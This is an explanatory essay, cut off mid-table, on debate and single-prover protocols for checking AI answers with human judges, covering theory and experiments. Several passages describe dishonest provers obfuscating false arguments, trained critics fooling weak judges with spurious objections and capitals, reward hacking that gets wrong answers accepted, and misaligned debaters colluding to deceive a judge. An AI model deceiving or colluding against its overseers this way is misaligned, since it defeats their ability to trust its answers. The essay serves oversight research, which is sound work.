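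Ideal play is very demanding, since Alice would have to count the primes among 10³⁰ numbers. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their only experiment, a judge network identified handwritten digits from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. A dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, which gave the honest side much more help than it would get in a debate in words.

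### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice is lying about. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument so that nobody knows which part is false. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them, but Alice claims that it has none. One of the two primes must be smaller than the number's square root, so she picks a point X below the square root and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If she places X well, Bob can only guess which, because reliably choosing the right one at every split would let him factor the number. Alice doesn't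 know either, but she can keep splitting, and wherever Bob guesses wrong, he ends up disputing a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano describe a method that needs no special numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues "A" and "if A, then F". Again, exactly one of the two is false. She can split each statement in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw.

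Bob can say he knows there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, sound argument. The judge would see almost the same thing in both cases, a complicated argument in which every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. For the RSA example, Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could solve this problem by explaining that the quick test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They could not find a similar solution for the physics problems they used in trials with human debaters. Two honest arguments they published already had around 20 to 30 parts when only partly written out, and judges often needed to be 99 per cent sure of a part to favour the honest side. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

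The problem greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in MA, for which a debater could write out the full argument, instead of all claims in PSPACE. Experts are often rightly confident of things they could not prove to a layperson step by step, and this kind of debate would not help with those.

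### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly efficient debate, which is designed to use as little human judgement as possible within this limit. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if necessary.

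An honest prover wins this debate with roughly the work it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People answer the same number of questions whether a contract has a hundred clauses or a hundred thousand. Obfuscation no longer works, because Alice can't assert "there is no factor below X" as a single step. She would have to write out every trial division, around 10³⁰⁸ of them for RSA-2048.

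People answer these questions only during training. When the system is in use, its answer stands unless the second prover objects.

People also disagree with each other, so the full version treats the oracle as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For each study, Alice states what share of people would say it has such a flaw. Suppose she says three-quarters for one study and Bob objects. The verifier then asks many people whether that study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

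Small errors in these shares can add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes a limit *K* on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If every share shifts by at most some amount, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most *K* times that amount. A conclusion that depends on one judgement has *K* = 1. If a conclusion needs 100 independent judgements all to be "yes", lowering each share from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the probability of a final "yes" to 37 per cent, so *K* is at least 63. The number of human answers grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

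The constant is large. The paper's protocol draws 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 answers about the disputed step, which is about 20 million when *K* = 1 and the logarithm is natural. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were interested in how the amount of work grows and presumably did not try to make this figure small, but a conclusion with *K* = 10 would still need a hundred times as many answers as one with *K* = 1.

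The theorems also assume that both provers can predict very accurately how people would answer any question, and that people could in principle check the entire argument. A capable system might reach a correct answer by a method that cannot be written out as a checkable argument of manageable length.

### Putting odds on each part

Writing out everything takes a lot of work even when it is possible. A prover defending a program would have to document why every line works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting claims into parts but makes Bob's job easier. He estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false part.

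1. Alice, the prover, gives her answer to the question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. For example, he can say that exactly one of them is false.
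4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the larger claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice earns the difference, provided that she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses it.
5. Alice chooses the subclaim whose estimate she wants to dispute, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins or loses the difference between that judgement and Bob's estimate.

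Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who eventually exposes a false estimate more than makes up for earlier losses.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob runs the quick test and gives a probability of zero to Alice's claim that the number has no factors. She divides the search range into ten parts. Bob says that exactly one part contains a factor but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. This is consistent with his earlier zero, and Alice earns nothing. She then divides one of the parts into ten smaller ones, and Bob gives each of these a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor.

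Suppose someone could now check one of the smaller parts. Alice says that 99 per cent is too low. She gains 0.01 if the part is clear and loses 0.99 if it contains the factor, which happens one time in a hundred, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to find the right part out of a hundred.

Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives a true claim a probability of 10 per cent. If he gives honest estimates for the subclaims, they contradict the 10 per cent and Alice earns the difference. If he keeps his estimates consistent, he has to underestimate at least one true subclaim, and Alice can pursue that one until a person confirms it.

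This only works if Bob's errors about the parts are large enough to be worth exposing. Suppose that Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He is then completely wrong about the proof but only one percentage point off about any step, so Alice can earn very little by disputing one. This tactic works less well against an argument from many studies. If 200 out of 300 studies show that a drug works, Bob has to cast doubt on 50 of the 200 to remove the majority. If he spreads that doubt evenly, his estimate for each of the 200 is 25 percentage points too low.

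The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if, at every split, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The proof has ρ = 100, and the argument from the majority of studies has ρ = 4. For a program, Alice would need enough overlapping tests that the conclusion would still hold despite some doubt about each one.

The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An honest estimator can, on average, defeat a false argument whether or not the argument is stable. But Bob can also defeat a true argument if it is unstable, so the protocol will reject some correct answers. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, because a single wrong step ruins them. The paper suggests that provers could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs,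 and use debate only for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

Even for stable arguments, the theorem does not yet provide a practical training method. Bob's computation grows with 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice could not present 300 studies at once. The reward for honesty also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the trainer might need on the order of a thousand debates to see a useful difference between honest and dishonest provers. Finally, the proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice.

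The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, so the July 2026 revision uses a new definition. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a prover-estimator game on long reading tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most experiments on debate are much simpler than these protocols. Two debaters argue for opposite answers over a few rounds, and the judge picks an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

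Early tests in 2022 used human debaters and long stories, and one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' mistakes with a human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recall in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

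Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge but used stronger language models as debaters. Debate helped, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which making a single adviser more capable had the opposite effect. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so made more mistakes.

These comparisons favor debate in two ways. First, the single adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time, however good the adviser is. An adviser free to argue for the answer it believes would be harder for debate to beat. Second, when the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help just by quoting the right passage, which is the same weakness as in Bowman and colleagues' reading test. In 2024, Kenton led a wider comparison covering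 mathematics, code, logic and images, with weak language models as judges. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to win debates by having them play against themselves. This made judges more accurate, which an earlier attempt at such training had not achieved. The toughest comparison was with two advisers who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. This comparison separates the benefit of rebuttal from the benefit of hearing both sides.

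Two later studies asked people about subjects on which many already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with questions chosen so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

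| Judge and subject | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

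In both studies, human judges did better with debate, but the gains were modest. Each question in Carro and colleagues' study had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and their debate group started from a lower level than the group with an adviser. The study's 507 human judgements come from five experiments, or about a hundred each. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions the debate did not cover, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test does not support this claim (p = 1.0).

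Groups of people judged more accurately than individuals. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined several people's votes on the same debate, giving the votes different weights. No way of combining language-model judges produced a significant gain. In panels of identical models, a judge that was the only one with the right answer changed its answer more often than a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer. Across the larger set of more than 40 experiments on language models, results were mixed, and debate did not help the models in most settings.

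*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the unfair adviser. A proposer defends its own answer to a code or logic problem, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

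In those experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The judge seems to have gained from one good second opinion. This doesn't fit the theory well, in which the rounds matter because they narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it.

### Training provers to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Even if an exchange between debaters does little when the model is fixed, it might still matter when a model is learning to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics. Alice solves a problem, Bob argues that her solution is wrong, and a weaker, fixed model judges whether her final answer is correct. One model learns to play both Alice and Bob. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure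 progress.

For comparison, they trained a model on the same judge's scores with no critic, which is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (the RLAIF in the paper's title). The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's real accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, because the model was learning to get wrong answers accepted. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between RLAIF's peak and that result. The two-point gain is small, but the stable accuracy matters more, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

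In early trials without a word limit, Bob won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though this may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even then, he used capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in a post about the work. They don't mind if Bob lies. Developers would deploy only Alice's first answer, and the debate is meant to make her answers withstand criticism, but a judge that responds to capitals may miss real errors.

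Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The two teams used different models and problems, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the word limit.

More rounds seem to help under this kind of pressure. Kenton and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, but that letting Alice reply to Bob offset this. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training with less compute by generating several answers and keeping the one that does best with the judge. Deeper debates also made the judge harder to exploit in this setup, but improving the critic along with the proposer gave no clear advantage over a critic that never changed. If that holds in full training, more of the benefit comes from having a critic than from the contest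 between two learners that the equilibrium theory describes.

Both provers must also try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned systems could cooperate to deceive the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model is inclined to collude. A debate between provers of very unequal ability could fail even without collusion, which is one reason to look for protocols that need only one prover.

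## Can one prover suffice when people must judge?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that one prover can be enough if a few wrong answers never change the conclusion, or if the answers follow a simple enough formula. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, proper incentives to argue, and at least one model that tells the truth. The need for a truthful model worries them most, because it rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

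Defenders of debate can fairly reply that although it asks a model to try to win, its designers look for rules under which honesty is the best way to win. The debaters don't always need equal ability either. In doubly efficient debate, an honest prover only has to be able to carry out the argument, however capable its opponent is. Human judges have also done better with debate than with a single adviser, but this is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' protocols. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the verifier in those protocols is an algorithm that asks people a few questions, whereas a person listening to an adviser has to reach the verdict themselves.

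A sound single-prover protocol rejects false claims however dishonest its prover is, whereas two dishonest debaters may get a false claim accepted if they cooperate. But single-prover protocols work for fewer tasks.

### Why one prover is not always enough

Sum-check needs a formula for every step of a computation, and there is no formula for human judgement. A person's answers can't replace the formula, because the verifier has to evaluate it at a random point. If a person judges clause 0 or clause 1 of a contract at one step, the verifier might need their answer about "clause 5", which doesn't exist, and that answer would have to lie on the same polynomial as the real ones.

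A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box. Shamir's theorem about single provers does not relativise, but the corresponding theorem about debate does.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rules out an efficient single-prover check that works for every computation that queries a black box. The difficult case is when the black box's answers are random and the conclusion depends on all of them. If the prover lies about one answer, the other answers don't reveal the lie, and a few spot checks will probably miss it.

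### Conclusions that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers never changes the conclusion. Their simplest protocol is for robust computations in which no question depends on an earlier answer.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. The prover and verifier run an *interactive proof of proximity* to show that the record leads to the conclusion "yes". The verifier reads only a few entries, so this kind of proof guarantees only that it will probably reject a record that differs from every acceptable one in more than a fraction ε of its entries.
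3. The prover sends the entries that the verifier chose to read. The verifier puts each of those questions to a person and rejects if any answer differs.
4. The prover uses the protocol for delegated computation to show that the computation really does ask those questions.

Without step 4, the prover could replace an awkward question with an easy one and answer it truthfully.

To see why the protocol is sound, suppose the right conclusion is "no". Because the computation is robust, any record that leads to "yes" differs from the true record in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the verifier would almost certainly reject the true record in step 2. The prover's only other option is to send false entries, but step 3 always catches a wrong answer, and step 4 almost always catches a substituted question.

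The number of questions people must answer grows with 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but the verifier's computing grows with ε times the total number of questions. A computation that tolerates 10 per cent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.1 per cent, so the developer can set ε to either figure. The lower figure requires about a hundred times as many human answers but, for a very long computation, about a hundredth of the computing. Human answers usually cost more than computing, which favours the higher figure.

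The protocol needs changes if later questions depend on earlier answers. In a literature review, for example, the next questions might depend on whether a study is an experiment. Step 4 then fails, because working out which questions arise in the computation requires the black box. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, where each level depends only on earlier ones, and run a proof of proximity for each level, starting from the last.

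Each of these proofs allows a few wrong entries, so the prover could change the early answers slightly from one proof to the next. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum, or summary, of the record for each level. No two different records close to the right one can have the same checksum. With *d* levels, people must answer roughly *d* times as many questions.

Robustness is also harder to achieve with several levels. Changing an early answer changes the later questions too, but it counts as a single change if those questions are answered truthfully, even when it sends the whole review in a different direction.

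### Proofs and arguments

The protocols above are proofs in the strict sense, meaning they are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give an *argument*, which is simpler and needs fewer questions but is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

1. The prover records all the questions and answers and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
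2. Using a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to "yes".
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier puts the questions to people.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the random picks miss all of them with probability at most 14 per cent. If at most a fraction ε are wrong, robustness ensures that the conclusion is right. For ε = 10 per cent, the verifier asks 20 questions. Asking 132 would reduce the chance of missing every wrong answer below one in a million. These numbers don't depend on how many levels the computation has.

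The fingerprint must commit the prover to one record. If the prover could find two records with the same fingerprint, it could wait for the verifier's picks and then open whichever record had correct answers in those places. Cryptographers believe that no feasible computation can find such a pair for a good fingerprint function, but nobody has proved it.

The restriction to provers with limited computing power may matter even though every real AI system meets it, because a prover more capable than its overseers might discover a weakness in the cryptography that they don't know about. A proof avoids this risk, but it still depends on the computation being robust and on people giving the right answers.

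### Averages and decisive judgements

Suppose an AI system has replied to 10,000 customers, and its developer wants to know whether people would judge at least half of the replies helpful. The prover states a judgement for every reply. If people would judge only 4,000 helpful, a prover that claims at least half are helpful must misstate at least 1,000 of its judgements, or 10 per cent. The 132 random checks would almost certainly find at least one of these misstatements.

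The developer could also estimate the share from a random sample, without a prover. But the number of judgements needed would grow with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for checking a prover's list. If the margin ε were one percentage point, 300 checks of the list would expose a false claim with 95 per cent probability, while a similarly reliable sample would need many thousands of judgements.

This task doesn't meet the paper's definition, which requires robustness on every input. If people would approve of 4,999 replies, changing one answer reverses the conclusion. However, the soundness proofs use robustness only where the claim is false, so they still cover any batch that falls far enough below the threshold, but there is no guarantee near it.

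Suppose a contract with 1,000 clauses is acceptable only if every clause is lawful. If one clause is unlawful, the prover has to misstate only one answer. With ε at 1/1,000, the argument would need 2,000 checks, twice the number of clauses. This problem applies to Chen and colleagues' own opening example, a contract in which every passage must be correct. Debate handles it easily because the opponent names the unlawful clause and a person checks it.

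Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. That protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against a prover that concentrates its lies on one clause. If 101 people judge each of 1,000 clauses and all agree, the prover has to change 51 of the 101,000 answers to flip the majority on one clause. That is about one in 2,000, an even smaller fraction than before.

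Overlapping questions would work better. The verifier could ask whether a random half of the contract contains an unlawful clause, and a single such clause would change the answer to about half of these questions. A few checks would then be enough, but a person would have to read half the contract for each check. Chen and colleagues leave a formal account of redundancy as an open problem.

Some debate protocols restrict their tasks too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) covers only sufficiently stable problems, the same class as prover-estimator debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) assumes a limit *K* on sensitivity, as doubly efficient debate does when human answers vary. But *K* limits the effect of small errors in all the answers, while robustness limits the effect of large errors in a few. If one judgement out of 1,000 alone determines the result, *K* is only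 1, yet the computation isn't robust.

The robust protocols therefore seem suited to tasks such as rating a model's average quality or summarising a large body of studies. They are a poor fit for finding one planted bug in a program or one act of sabotage in an AI agent's log.

Even for suitable tasks, the honest prover needs access to the same black box as the verifier. In practice it would have to predict people's answers, and the verifier rejects if even one checked answer differs. A prover whose predictions are right 99 per cent of the time would fail a 20-question check 18 per cent of the time and a 132-question check 73 per cent of the time. A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but the published protocols don't allow any. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave debate between provers with only an approximately correct oracle as an open question.

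The verifier also needs a description of the computation, as in sum-check. Here, that means the questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues list tasks that nobody can describe this way as another open problem.

### Answers that follow a formula

Chen and colleagues' other condition drops robustness and requires the black box's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, which the verifier doesn't need to know. For example, suppose the black box squares whatever number it receives, again in the field of 101 elements. A computation sends it 3 and then 5, so the true answers are 9 and 25.

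1. The prover finds a polynomial for the questions, G(*i*) = 2*i* + 1, which gives 3 at *i* = 1 and 5 at *i* = 2. It finds another for the answers, F(*i*) = 4*i*² + 4*i* + 1, which gives 9 and 25. It commits to both cryptographically.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation reaches "yes" when G supplies the questions and F the answers.
3. The verifier picks a random value of *i*, say 10. The prover reveals that G(10) is 21 and F(10) is 37, and proves that these values match its commitments.
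4. The verifier asks the black box about 21, gets 37, and accepts.

To pass off 26 as the answer about 5, the prover could commit to 4*i*² + 5*i* instead of F. That gives 46 at *i* = 10, so the verifier would reject it. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two values of *i*, so a false F goes undetected with probability at most 2/101.

The real protocol uses a much larger field. With a million questions, a black box of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of escaping detection is about 3 × 10⁻³¹, not counting the risk that the prover breaks the cryptography. The verifier asks one question however long the computation is, but the prover may need up to 100 million answers to construct F, a hundred for each question in the original computation.

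A person can't act as the black box, because it has to answer at every point in the field, including points such as 21 that correspond to no meaningful question. Chen and colleagues suggest databases such as the web as an application, since any table of data can be extended to a polynomial. But calculating that polynomial at a random point generally means going through the whole table, so the verifier would need someone it trusts to do this. The condition could fit a fixed archive with a trusted keeper, or a score that adds up weighted ratings. Nobody has shown that it fits human judgement. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

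The table compares the four protocols. ℓ is the total number of questions in the computation, *n* is the length of the input, *D* is the depth of the circuit describing the computation, and 2 to the power −σ is the permitted error. The figures are growth rates only, and they leave out logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the overhead of the cryptography. In every protocol, the honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation.

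| Protocol | Sound against | Questions the verifier asks | Rounds | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level | Any prover | σ/ε | *D* | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, *d* levels | Any prover | σ*d*/ε | *dD* | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, any number of levels | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + *n* |
| Low-degree black box | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | log *n* | *n* |

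### Signed answers

The protocol in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) needs neither condition and no honest opponent. Whoever answers a question digitally signs the question and answer together. The prover then shows that it holds a record that leads to "yes" and contains only valid signatures. To change even one answer, it would have to forge a signature. The verifier doesn't question anyone, so the protocol works for the contract as well as for the customer replies. The protocol is an argument because it relies on cryptography. The verifier must also trust the signers to sign only genuine answers and to keep their keys secret.

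Signatures reduce the verifier's work, but a person still has to judge and sign all 1,000 clauses of the contract. The robust protocols need only a sample of human answers if the prover can predict the rest. Signing makes most sense when a second party wants to rely on judgements that experts have already made. In one of Chiesa and colleagues' examples, the protocol can prove to an employer that a physician's judgements support a finding that an employee is fit to work at heights, without revealing the medical records. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that, without signatures, neither a single prover nor debate can offer such privacy for every computation that consults a black box, because the verifier may have to put the confidential data into its own questions.

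## What if the verifier makes mistakes?

The protocols in the previous section treat a person's answer as correct by definition. Chen and colleagues tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers, but only in the prover's record. Real reviewers misread dates and overlook lines. Zhang and colleagues make the person the verifier and work out what guarantees are possible if that person sometimes gets a check wrong.

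### Asking for one detail at a time

Their main example is the conference schedule mentioned earlier, which a language model claims has no conflicts. The organiser asks about one requirement at a time, for example whether a speaker called Lee is ever in two sessions at once. The model points to Lee's entries, and the organiser compares the times with the original records. A keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45 would conflict. The schedule and the records stay fixed during the review. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or the review time runs out.

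The theorems need three numbers for each check:

- *q*, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly;
- *c*, the lowest probability that the organiser carries out the check correctly;
- *a*, the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer, meaning a true one that is enough to pass the check.

The bound *q* must hold for every prover. In this example it does, because the organiser chooses which requirement to check at random. If one of 20 requirements fails, the check misses the conflict with probability 19/20 whatever the model outputs, so *q* is 0.95.

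A false claim then passes the organiser's actual check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *c* is 0.99, this bound is 0.9505. It assumes the worst case, in which every slip lets a false claim through. An earlier model by Zhang and Sedoc, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, assumed an idealised "Effective Verifier" and independent rounds. The 2026 model makes neither assumption, but its bounds must hold whatever has happened earlier in the review.

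### Evidence and a threshold

The organiser keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. After each passed check, they divide the total by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check, and a failed check sets the total to zero. Before the review begins, the organiser chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. They accept the claim once the total reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5 per cent.

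By Theorem 1, the soundness theorem, if the claim is false, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however the prover adapts its answers. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler making fair bets. If a false claim has a 0.95 probability of passing, the evidence grows by a factor of 1/0.95 when it passes and falls to zero when it fails, so on average the evidence doesn't grow. If the evidence had more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20, its average would exceed its starting value of 1.

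Because the theorem covers the chance of *ever* reaching the threshold, the organiser can decide during the review when to stop. An ordinary statistical test with a fixed number of checks loses its guarantee if the reviewer keeps adding checks until the results look good. The organiser can also mix strong and weak checks. Passing a check that would expose a false claim half the time doubles the evidence, while passing one that would expose it one time in 20 adds about 5 per cent. With no slips, four strong checks and five weak ones reach the threshold of 20.

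*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same kind of sequential evidence to the scores that verifiers give AI agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, it limits false alarms about runs that would have succeeded, but it relies on calibration data.

Under Theorem 2, the completeness theorem, the organiser accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds needed to reach the threshold. If *a* and *c* are both 0.99 and the review takes ten rounds, this minimum is about 82 per cent. The theorem also requires that the threshold can be reached in the time available.

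### How long should a review be?

With 20 requirements and one conflict, the probability that *n* random checks all miss the conflict is 0.95 to the power *n*. This falls below 5 per cent at 59 checks. Now suppose that the organiser never overlooks a conflict but wrongly fails a sound requirement once in 100 checks. A schedule with no conflicts survives all 59 checks with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 per cent. (If slips can also hide a conflict, the formula above requires 60 checks.)

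| Random checks | Schedule with one conflict accepted (at most) | Schedule with no conflicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 22 | 32% | 80% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The figures in the middle column are upper limits because they include only the chance of missing the conflict. The organiser would also reject some of these schedules by wrongly failing a sound requirement.

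A longer review accepts fewer schedules, both sound and unsound, so the limit on false acceptance sets a minimum length and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. Sometimes no length satisfies both. An organiser who wants to accept at least 80 per cent of the sound schedules can make at most 22 checks, which is too few to keep false acceptance below 5 per cent. A review of 59 checks would meet both targets only if the organiser wrongly failed a sound requirement no more than about once in 265 checks.

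Stronger checks make it much easier to keep both false acceptances and false rejections rare. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each check exposes a false claim 80 per cent of the time, and the reviewer starts out 98.5 per cent reliable and becomes slightly less reliable each round. Using anywhere from 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptance below 10 per cent and false rejection below 20 per cent.

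In their own version of the schedule, with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is 90 per cent reliable, reaching the threshold takes 332 passed random checks, far more than the 20 rounds they allow. If the reviewer spends four-fifths of the rounds following up the model's answers, it takes 1,663 rounds. Follow-up questions may well be the most useful, but nobody can say in advance how likely they are to find a conflict, so the theorem does not count them towards the threshold.

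For this task, a full audit, which checks every requirement once, works better. If there are 20 requirements and the verifier wrongly passes or fails a requirement once in 100 checks, a full audit accepts a schedule with one conflict less than 1 per cent of the time and one with no conflicts about 82 per cent of the time. Random sampling takes three times as many checks and does worse, because it repeats some requirements and misses others. Zhang and colleagues point out that a full audit would settle the claim if nobody made mistakes. Random checks are worthwhile when the list is too long to check in full and a false claim would fail a large share of it, as with the rewritten proofs of the PCP theorem.

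Rejecting at the first failed check is also needlessly strict if the slips are random. The organiser could instead recheck any requirement that seems to fail and reject only if it fails again. A sound requirement would then be rejected only once in 10,000 checks, so a sound schedule would pass all 60 checks with probability 99.4 per cent, while false acceptance would stay just below 5 per cent. But this assumes that the second check is independent of the first, which is not true if the organiser misunderstands the records and so makes the same mistake twice.

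Reaching the threshold of 20 does not make the claim 95 per cent likely to be true. Suppose a poor model produces 1,000 schedules, of which 900 have one conflict and 100 are sound. If the organiser again wrongly fails a sound requirement once in 100 checks, the review with 59 checks would accept about 24 of the 900 flawed schedules and 55 of the 100 sound ones. About 30 per cent of the accepted schedules would have a conflict.

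The theorem also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises a rejected schedule and the organiser starts again, each faulty version has a new chance of being accepted. With six faulty versions and a 5 per cent chance each, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 26 per cent. The organiser could keep it at 5 per cent by raising the threshold from 20 to 120, but each review would then take longer.

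### Many small checks or one large one

One thorough check may in principle catch every error, but it may be hard for a person to carry out. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a claim that a matrix C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. The thorough check multiplies A by B and compares the result with C.

The small check, which Freivalds published in 1977, uses a random list *t* of 20 zeros and ones. The reviewer multiplies B by *t*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *t*. If C has one wrong entry, the two results differ whenever *t* has a 1 in the position matching that entry's column, which happens half the time. If C has several wrong entries, the errors may cancel out, but at most half the time. A false claim therefore passes each correctly executed check with probability at most 1/2, and passes five independent checks with probability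 at most about 3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues either divide the same total effort among the small checks or put all of it into the large one. They want a false acceptance rate of at most 5 per cent and a false rejection rate of at most 10 per cent.

| Review | Limit on false acceptance | Limit on false rejection |
|---|---|---|
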